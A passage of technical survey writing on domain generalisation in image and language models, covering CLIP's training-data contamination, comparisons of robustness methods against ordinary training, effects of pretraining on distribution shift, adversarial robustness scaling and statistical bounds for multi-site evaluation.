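Neither study settled whether CLIP recognises a sketched violin because it has learned what violins look like in general or because it has trained on millions of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing the sketches from the training data.

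Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. *Sample contamination* means that the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images. *Domain contamination* means that it contains other images from the same domain, even if none are copies. If a test includes a pencil sketch of a violin, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, and a pencil sketch of a teapot is domain contamination.

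Radford and colleagues had earlier looked for duplicates of test images in CLIP's training data and found that they made little difference. In 2023, several members of Mayilvahanan's team removed the images most similar to the test sets from a web training set, and CLIP still performed well. But the remaining training data included at least 11 million *renditions*, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other stylised pictures.

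To remove a whole domain, the team first had to identify the images in it. They removed near-duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million images, and labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Images that keep fine texture count as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures such as collages as ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used the rest for tuning and testing.

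The team set a strict threshold because purity mattered more than size. On the tuning images, 98 percent of the pictures that the classifier labelled natural were natural, but it found only 41 percent of the natural ones. Applied to the full collection, the classifiers produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team set aside the remaining 64 percent as ambiguous. Judging by the error rates on hand-labelled images, between 400,000 and 1.2 million pictures in LAION-Natural are probably not natural, so the set may still contain some renditions.

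The test sets needed cleaning too. At a looser threshold, the classifiers labelled about 10 percent of ImageNet-R and 14 percent of the paintings in DomainNet as natural images. Cleaning at the strict threshold cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to fewer than 16,000.

The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size, about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

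| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million natural images replaced with renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The model trained on the random sample did nearly as well on renditions, although only an estimated 8 to 14 percent of the sample's images were clear renditions. The sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, some of which probably helped. Cleaning the tests most affected the model trained only on natural images. It had scored 21.98 percent on the original rendition tests, partly because some of the test images were photographs.

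Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between training on natural images and training on random web samples, using datasets of 4 to 57 million images. At each size, they divided the natural-only model's accuracy by that of the model trained on an equally large random sample. The ratio was around 1 or higher on natural test sets but only about 0.4 on most rendition sets, and it barely changed with size. Because CLIP models improve with more data, the nearly constant ratio means that the natural-only model also improved on renditions but did not close the relative gap.

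They expect the ratio to hold for larger training sets too. That is plausible, but their experiments cover only a 14-fold range of training set sizes, and the largest training sets contain billions of images.

The filter may have removed more than a style. The team didn't balance the kinds of object in the two sets, and some objects may appear online mostly as drawings. Removing the ambiguous images could also have caused some of the drop in accuracy, but the models with renditions put back are good evidence against this, since they had no ambiguous images either and still scored above 40 percent. The imbalance in objects is harder to rule out, though the natural-only model's high accuracy on photographs suggests that its training data was not missing many of the tested objects.

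### What photographs and other styles contribute

CLIP learned something about renditions from photographs alone. Its score of 17.81 percent is far above what guessing would achieve, which is well under 1 percent because the tests have hundreds of classes. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes, the models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Both kinds of image therefore help, but an added rendition improves accuracy on renditions much more than an added photograph does.

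For both domains together, the paper's main text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Equal parts fall within both ranges, but a developer should not rely on anything more precise.

Training on photographs alone is also a severe test of breadth, because it leaves out every artistic style. A developer who collects data widely is more likely to have paintings and clip art and lack only sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size that combined ImageNet photographs with styles from DomainNet, then tested all the models on sketches of the same classes.

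| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes as well | 44.3% |

Including four other styles in training closed about 43 percent of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the tested classes. This is a substantial benefit for a domain absent from the training data, so it would be too strong to conclude that CLIP's robustness comes only from contamination. However, more than half of the gap remained.

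Which styles a developer adds also matters. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some helped a great deal and others slightly lowered accuracy. No combination worked for Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of crude doodles. They found that Quickdraw images share few features with the other styles and that the network processes them largely separately, so what it learns from a painting of a dog helps little with a doodle of one.

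The table also shows that adding sketches of other classes did not help, and slightly reduced accuracy when the training data already included the other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that sees sketches of cats but never of dogs may learn that a sketch is probably a cat. They replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, so that this shortcut could no longer favour a wrong answer. Accuracy then rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent with the other styles present, and from 19.2 to 27.1 percent without them. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, partial coverage of a domain can mislead a classifier, much as a second hospital with a different rate of disease can.

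### What fine-tuned models owe to pretraining

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on labelled images for their own task. Recent domain generalisation methods do the same, so a high score on an unseen domain may reflect what CLIP learned in pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for a property of the pretrained model that predicts which test images a fine-tuned model gets right.

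They first measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, but this predicted accuracy only weakly. They then measured *alignment*, which is how close an image's embedding is to its correct label's embedding before any fine-tuning (the product $u \cdot v$ in CLIP's loss). Alignment was a strong predictor. Fine-tuned models got almost none of the worst-aligned images right and nearly all of the best-aligned ones.

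Similarity to the training data was a good guide in Lin and Heckel's MRI experiments. The difference may lie in the task. A network that reconstructs an image needs to have seen similar images, while a classifier must also have learned to connect them with the right word. A photograph of a street with a small car may closely resemble many web images whose captions mention only the architecture. Teterwak and colleagues found that images tend to have lower alignment when the labelled object is small.

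They removed images that were probably mislabeled or had the answer written in them, then split the five DomainBed image collections by alignment. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains, except in the last row, where the model also trained on images from the test domain. CLIPood is an explicit robustness training method that keeps the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
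|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood's accuracy is almost 28 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones, but some of the poorly aligned images are hard, since even the model trained on the test domain drops by 15. A fairer measure is how far CLIPood trails that model, which is about 6 points on well-aligned images and 19 on poorly aligned ones.

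Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and do not learn new ones. Their figures support a milder claim. CLIPood improves on untuned CLIP by 5.7 points on well-aligned images and 9.0 points on poorly aligned ones, so fine-tuning does teach it something about poorly aligned images. But it achieves nearly half of the possible improvement on well-aligned images and only a third on poorly aligned ones.

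The averages also hide a domain that web data covers badly. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, CLIPood classifies 19.9 percent of the poorly aligned images correctly, while a model trained on the test location classifies 83.2 percent correctly. The animals are recognisable, but CLIP's pretraining and the images from other camera locations were not enough to classify most of them. On PACS, a set of photographs and images in common art styles, untuned CLIP already scores 97.0 percent, which leaves very little room to measure whether a method generalises.

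### Benchmark domains that lie close together

Besides contamination, the standard benchmarks may be too easy for CLIP because their held-out domains differ only slightly from the training domains. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, measured how out-of-distribution each benchmark domain is for a network trained on another, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together.

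In a harder test, CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet and evaluated on 33 other datasets. Each dataset's distance from ImageNet was the average of an image score and a class-name score. This distance had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score alone and −0.10 for the image score alone. Unfamiliar concepts thus seem to matter at least as much as unfamiliar styles, which fits the finding that alignment with the label predicts accuracy better than the look of the image does. On the most distant datasets, every method that retrained the entire network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

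Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget domains it had already seen. They trained it until a small classifier could no longer tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other knowledge. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for a control model that had only the ordinary training. When they then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with existing methods, the results on distant datasets were even worse than before.

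This is weaker evidence than removing the images before training would provide. The altered model also lost about three points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so some of the later decline may come from general damage. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a different set of sketches, fell by less than one point relative to the control. CLIP had apparently lost something specific to DomainNet but could still recognise sketches. Son and colleagues chose this approach because they considered retraining CLIP without selected domains too expensive. Training without selected domains is feasible at a smaller scale, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained about 28 models of the same design, on at most tens of millions of images each, in roughly 8,000 GPU hours.

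## Broad coverage compared with explicit robustness training

Much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches and paintings comes from the images in its training data, and OpenAI used no special method to make it robust to distribution shift. This leaves open whether such a method could have achieved the same accuracy with narrower data. Researchers have studied this question by training models on the same data with and without robustness methods, and by measuring how much broader data improves models trained without them.

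### The comparisons of 2020

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for generalising to unseen domains, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods on equal terms. They ran ERM and eight explicit methods on seven image collections. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

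Choosing the settings is itself a problem because a developer has no labelled images from the new domain. The first two columns of the table show results for the settings that did best on held-out images from the training domains. The last column shows results for the settings that did best on images from the test domain, which a developer would not have. All figures are percent accuracy on unseen domains.

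| Method | Average of seven collections | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Some methods did considerably worse than ERM on particular datasets, such as DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7 percent and ERM scored 41.2 percent.

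Colored MNIST is a partial exception. IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points when settings were chosen using data from the test domain, but did no better than ERM when they were chosen using data from the training domains. Colour also predicts the label in held-back training images, so choosing settings the usual way favours networks that rely on colour. IRM could avoid this shortcut only with information about the new domain that developers usually lack.

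In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied the training method and kept the training domains fixed, so they did not measure what extra domains add, although their results are often cited as evidence that broad data is enough. ImageNet pretraining and training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images also gave most of their ERM networks some protection against shift. Such copies help most when they imitate the differences between domains. The comparison also used average accuracy, which can hide domains where a model fails, as the two-classifier example of Dwork and colleagues showed.

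Taori and colleagues came closer to comparing explicit robustness interventions with larger training sets. Their 204 ImageNet models included 86 with an explicit intervention, such as adversarial training or special image augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. They tested the models on natural shifts, meaning unmodified photographs from a different source. One such shift was ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

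The interventions gave little or no effective robustness on most of these shifts. Training on more data sometimes helped, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were small and did not reliably increase with the amount of data. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and the best of several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2.

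The results were different on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions. Extra data raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points. Without any extra data, one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, and a combination of two augmentation methods reached 11.2. The finding that interventions hardly help therefore applies to new photographs of familiar objects, but much less to changes of style.

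### Better baselines and harder tasks

Later work strengthened the case for ordinary training. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) still minimised average loss but improved most other parts of the training procedure. They trained each network until it stopped improving, then retrained it on all the data, including the images first held back for validation. They also started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's weights over training.

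With a ResNet-50, this recipe raised average accuracy on five DomainBed collections from 64.2 to 68.9 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for the best earlier combination of special methods. With ViT-B, a transformer, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 78.6 percent.

Whether ERM++ still counts as ordinary training is debatable. Its most valuable component is weight averaging, without which the ResNet-50 score falls to 65.9 percent. Averaging keeps the network closer to its pretrained starting point, so fine-tuning erases less of what it learned before. MIRO, an explicit robustness method, has a similar effect because it adds a loss term that keeps the new features close to the pretrained ones. MIRO improves the older ERM baseline by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5, probably because ERM++ already preserves the same knowledge in a different way.

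The choice of pretrained weights made an even larger difference. With the ERM++ recipe and a ViT-B network, accuracy was 65.3 percent starting from ImageNet weights, 76.9 percent from CLIP and 78.6 percent from DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images and CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so again the larger dataset did not give the higher accuracy. On satellite photographs, which web collections cover less well, a network starting from CLIP scored 48.2 percent, about the same as the 48.1 percent for a ResNet-50 starting from ImageNet weights. DINOv2 reached 54.8 percent, so the pretraining method matters as well as the training images.

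Dong, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026). They trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions, diagnose motor faults and judge sentiment, using ERM and eight special methods. They conclude that the special methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, and that none is best everywhere. MBCD, the best method for recognising actions in kitchens from video and sound, came last in fault diagnosis.

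Their figures support special methods more than this conclusion suggests. In fault diagnosis, a method called MOOSA, which gives the network extra training tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, scored 78.2 percent, while ERM scored 69.9. MOOSA's average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ERM's in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. Eight of the ten use different combinations of inputs from the same two video collections, so they are not independent, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

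The same benchmark allows a rough comparison between adding a domain and changing the method. One collection has videos from three kitchens. The table gives average accuracy in an unseen kitchen for networks that use video and sound.

| Training data | ERM | Best special method |
|---|---|---|
| One kitchen | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| Two kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% |

Adding a second kitchen improved ERM by 8.5 points, a larger gain than the best special method gave with one kitchen. The special method still added about 5 points with two kitchens, so the two gains were nearly additive, and a developer who had collected the second kitchen's videos would still have had a reason to use the method. The second kitchen also increased the number of videos, so its benefit did not come from variety alone.

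Dong and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in multi-domain training to source coverage, and results from web-scale models support this for one kind of shift. When the test videos showed humans, animals or cartoon characters performing the same actions, CLIP scored 91.1 percent without any training on the task. The best specialized method using video and sound scored about 71 percent, and a network trained on the target domain scored 92.8 percent. On the kitchen videos, the best web-scale model scored 39.7 percent, about 20 points below ERM. The actions in these videos are harder to tell apart, and web data covers first-person kitchen footage much less well than cartoons.

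### When domains disagree about the label

In most of these collections, the correct label does not depend on the domain. A dog is labeled "dog" in both photographs and cartoons. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two ERMs*, argue that this is why pooled ERM is so hard to beat. Under this kind of shift, called covariate shift, one classifier can be right in every domain, and a large enough network trained on pooled data can find it. They call it *posterior drift* when the same input needs different labels in different domains.

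Suppose doctors at two clinics use different thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. On a certain kind of borderline chest X-ray, clinic A's doctors diagnose pneumonia 90 percent of the time and clinic B's doctors 10 percent of the time. If a network is trained on equal numbers of these X-rays from both clinics, half of them will be labeled pneumonia, so either answer will be wrong half of the time. A network that is also given the clinic as an input can be right 90 percent of the time. Adding more X-rays from either clinic, or from other clinics with their own thresholds, would not help the first network.

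Zhu and colleagues call training with such extra information *domain-informed ERM*, and prove how much it can gain. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{inf}}$ be the lowest possible error rates without and with the information, and let $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{inf}}$ be the classifiers that achieve them. Then

$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{inf}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}(f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_{\text{inf}})\right]$$

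The margin $\gamma$ is the difference in probability between the most likely label and the next, given the input and the information about the domain. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. In the clinic example, the margin is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the classifiers disagree on half of the films, so the information lowers the error rate by at least 0.4, which matches the actual drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Under covariate shift, the two classifiers can agree on every input, and the information does not lower the error rate of a sufficiently flexible network.

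In one experiment, the domains are people who rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and often disagreed. Pooled ERM predicted 49.1 percent of the ratings correctly. IRM, group DRO and CORAL scored between 48.1 and 49.1 percent, since they also learn a single rule for all raters. Adding a description of the rater, such as their age and the region where they grew up, raised accuracy to 90.5 percent.

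The gain from a demographic profile is surprisingly large. If some raters contributed to both the training and the test data, a detailed profile could identify them almost as well as a name, and part of the gain would not carry over to new people. In a second experiment, a model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews by 1,334 reviewers who were absent from training. Accuracy rose from 72.2 to 73.4 percent when the model also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. This is a more cautious estimate of what a developer can expect in a new domain, though the gain from any extra information depends on how well it predicts the domain's labelling rule.

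The remedy also depends on information that is valid in the new domain. A short description of how a clinic defines pneumonia would help at a new clinic, but a scanner's mark may mislead there, as in the chest X-ray networks of Compton and colleagues.

### The part of a model that pretraining can still influence

Breadth can come from the task data or from earlier pretraining, and the two have different effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the difference with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Training starts from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which represent the result of pretraining, and adjusts them by gradient descent on the fine-tuning data.

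The theorem assumes that the fine-tuning inputs vary only within a subspace $W$ of the space of possible inputs, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, the weights then converge to

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term, $w^*$, lies within the subspace and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to that subspace. It remains from pretraining because each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, which can't change them in a direction where no input has a component.

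Suppose a model has two features, and the fine-tuning data vary only along the first. The best weights for these data are $(2, 0)$, and the initial weights are $(0.5, -1)$. Fine-tuning changes the first weight from 0.5 to 2 and leaves the second at $-1$, giving $(2, -1)$.

The first feature could be a sign of lung disease, and the second could be 0 for adults and 1 for children, with fine-tuning data from a hospital that treats only adults. An adult with the sign gets a score of 2 regardless of the initial weights. A child with the same sign gets $2 - 1 = 1$, where the $-1$ comes entirely from pretraining. With initial weights of $(0.5, -3)$, the child's score would be $-1$ and the diagnosis would change. Pretraining therefore determines how the model extrapolates, for better or worse, but has no effect where the fine-tuning data already determine the prediction. If the first feature is a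 shortcut, the model will learn it however broad the pretraining data were.

Because neural networks are not linear, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions on them. They first compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness among the pretrained models was 1.80 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs.

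They then altered ImageNet to create shifts of known type. In one in-support shift, a colour tint matched the image's class in training but not in the test. In another, only the class frequencies changed. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and a second pretrained model had almost no effective robustness on either shift, and varying the strength of the bias made no difference. The same models had significant effective robustness on two out-of-support shifts, one with tints that never appeared in training and one with upside-down images.

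Natural shifts are harder to categorize. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images in each shifted test set, and used it to pick out the test images that could have come from ImageNet. For sketches and renditions, pretraining helped much more on the images that looked unlike ImageNet. For ImageNet-V2, it helped very little on either group. They suggest that ImageNet-V2 contains harder photographs, so extrapolation isn't the main difficulty. That is plausible, but it makes the rule less useful in advance, because a developer can't tell whether pretraining will help just from how unfamiliar the images look.

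### Fixing the bias separately

If pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but leaves biases in place, a developer with both problems needs a second remedy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, using images from 2002 to 2012 for training and images from 2016 and 2017 for testing. They measured accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst, so to score well, a model had to handle both later years and regions underrepresented in the training data.

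Their second remedy was Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's final layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more than either alone. The two remedies corrected largely different images, and the combined model corrected most of the images that either had corrected alone. This is good evidence that they address separate failures, because two remedies for the same failure would have corrected many of the same images.

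Another experiment goes against the usual preference for large and varied fine-tuning data. CelebA is a large set of celebrity photographs in which 24 percent of the women but only 2 percent of the men are blond. A network trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a shortcut, and then it does badly on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

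Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images. Half were CelebA photographs of women, and half were copies edited to change each woman's hair from blond to another colour or the reverse. This model was accurate overall and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full collection, even though the 64 images included no men. Networks trained from scratch on such edited pairs also avoided the shortcut, but were considerably less accurate even with many more images, because they lacked the variety that pretraining supplied.

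Balancing the groups did less well than editing in the tests, and it requires the developer to already suspect that gender is the shortcut. Editing doesn't require this. The two images in an edited pair show the same person, with the same gender, age, pose and background, so the pair breaks the link between hair colour and all of these at once, including links that nobody has noticed. The difficulty is making an edit that changes only the label. This is easy enough for hair colour, but for pneumonia it would require a convincing picture of the same patient's lungs without the disease.

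### How well the rule holds up

The theorem guarantees that fine-tuning preserves whatever pretraining contributed outside the fine-tuning data. This guarantee doesn't extend to real networks, because they use the same weights to process familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that models pretrained on the largest and most diverse datasets lost the most robustness after fine-tuning on small ones, and ended up less robust than models with narrower pretraining. The collapse occurred in CLIP models, where it grew with the scale of pretraining, but not in the study's supervised models. Methods that limit forgetting helped, which fits the success of weight averaging in ERM++.

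The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath et al., 2023) tested models fine-tuned on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of images. On wildlife photographs and on tissue slides from different hospitals, some models pretrained only on ImageNet did better than CLIP. Several explicit interventions that worked with the full tissue data failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 slides. The exception was WiSE-FT, which averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning. It improved robustness on both datasets, with small and large amounts of data.

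These results narrow the optimistic half of the rule. Broad pretraining can help with unfamiliar inputs if it covered something similar and fine-tuning does not destroy what the model learned. Theory for other kinds of model has a similar limit. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) gives robustness guarantees for pretrained transformers only when the test distribution lies within the support of the pretraining distribution. Broad coverage is most promising when a shift is outside the support of the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining.

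The claim that pretraining does not remove biases introduced by the fine-tuning data has mostly held up in language models. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious correlations in fine-tuning data at strengths of 10 and 90 percent. Despite their very broad pretraining, the models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. Two methods that learn from judgements of better and worse answers were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, but no method was best on every task.

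The exceptions may arise partly because few real correlations are perfect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite language researchers who argue that pretrained models learn more from the rare examples where a shortcut fails. A network trained from scratch might treat a handful of blond men as noise, while a pretrained one can detect what they have in common with blond women. If so, pretraining would indirectly reduce reliance on a shortcut, provided the fine-tuning data include some counterexamples.

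Pretraining can also introduce biases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes correlations that a language model picks up in pretraining from those that fine-tuning adds. In the two-feature example, an inherited bias would be a misleading value of the second weight. Fine-tuning cannot correct it if the second feature never varies in the data, and a developer who tests only on similar data will not find it.

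### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A low average error gives little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs on which the model fails. Suppose an attacker can alter a film in 10,000 ways, and the classifier gets exactly one altered version of each film wrong. Its accuracy is 99.99 percent on randomly altered films, but zero against an attacker who can find the misclassified version every time.

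The attacker makes one version 10,000 times as common as it was among random alterations. Under the earlier bound for deployment in a different population, this turns an error of 0.0001 into an error of 1. Collecting more random examples helps little, because a developer would need about 10,000 altered copies of a film to expect to see its bad version once, and correcting that version may create another. Adversarial training instead searches for the bad versions.

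Real models show a similar contrast between average and worst-case accuracy. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to classify text and then ran automated attacks on them. They measured an attack's success rate as the share of correct answers it turned into wrong ones. The smallest model classified at least 86 percent of film reviews correctly, but the attack succeeded on almost all of these. For the largest model, with about 12 billion parameters, the success rate was below 20 percent.

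Size was not a reliable defence, however. In spam detection, where even the smallest model was 98 percent accurate, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that compares word lengths, size made no difference. More pretraining data did not obviously solve the problem either. The second family, Qwen2.5, was trained on about 60 times as much text as the first, but its larger models were still no safer than its smaller ones on the spam task. The two families also differ in other ways, so this is only a weak test of data breadth.

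Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate. The most dependable benefit of size was that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computing power. At every size Howe and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that it might eventually pass to defenders of sufficiently large, adversarially trained models. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation.

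For images, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models with training sets of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. With $x$ training images, the average success rate of their attacks, in percent, roughly follows

$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} x$$

Ten times as many images therefore lower the rate by about 3.2 points. Over the whole range of training sets, the formula gives a fall from about 36 to 23 percent. Reaching zero would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ images, which suggests that more data alone will not be enough. Ten times as many parameters lower the rate by 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or size, and the effect of data alone may be smaller than 3.2 points.

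The test was also lenient. Besides deliberately misleading patterns, the "attacks" included random noise, ordinary image corruptions and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. Most of these are natural or random variation, which broad data should cover best. An attacker who searched for the worst input to each model would probably have succeeded more often, so the results are better evidence of general robustness than of security. Curation mattered more than volume here too. DINOv2's largest version had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3 percent, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

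Adversarial training also has a coverage problem. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images partly covered by geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colours. A developer who doesn't train on the alteration an attacker later uses has much the same problem as one who never collected films from a certain kind of hospital.

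More data helps adversarial training against the alterations it covers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, using many synthetic images of varying quality. Robust accuracy rose with model and dataset size, and Zimmerli and colleagues report that it levels off near 90 percent. Part of the remaining error comes from altered images that people also misjudge, and no method should be expected to fix that part. In this case, broad data improved adversarial training but did not replace it.

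Adversarial training does not replace broad data either. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested, robustness to small adversarial changes had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points, on one natural shift, which tests whether a model gives the same answer for neighbouring frames of a video. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network with ordinary training, because they had lost more accuracy on ordinary images than their added robustness could offset.

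## Whether a broad evaluation suite can stand in for training coverage

Testing a classifier on data from more hospitals gives the developer information about it but, unlike training on that data, doesn't change the classifier. If it misreads children's X-rays, it will misread them just as often after a test at a children's hospital. An evaluation suite can still stand in for training coverage indirectly, by showing that the missing coverage does no harm or by leading the developer to pick a different model or collect more data.

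Picking a different model helps only if one of the candidates is already robust. Collecting data helps more when the developer knows why accuracy dropped. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a drop in accuracy into three parts. In their example, a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job is 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland.

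The method compares the two states on a shared population $S$, which consists mainly of the kinds of people common in both. Let $P$ be West Virginia's population and $Q$ Maryland's, and let $R_P$ and $R_Q$ be the model's average loss on a given kind of person in each state. The increase in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

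| Part of the increase | What a large value suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]$ | Maryland has more of the familiar people whom the model already found hard | Reweight the West Virginia data |
| $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]$ | Similar people have different chances of having a job in Maryland | Collect labels in Maryland, or add features |
| $\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$ | Maryland has kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia | Survey those people and retrain |

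This takes some labelled data from Maryland, but less than training a new model there would. If the developer then trains on the Maryland data, Maryland is no longer an unseen domain, so the next test has to use data from somewhere else.

### What a clean sheet of passes establishes

Suppose the developer leaves the classifier alone and only wants to know how often it will fail. Let $p$ be the share of hospitals where its error is above the acceptable threshold. If the $K$ test hospitals are independent draws from the population where the classifier will be used, it passes at all of them with probability $(1-p)^K$. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the share of failing hospitals:

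$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

| Test hospitals, all passed | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Except for small $K$, the bound is close to $3/K$. A single failure among 20 hospitals raises it from 14 to about 22 percent.

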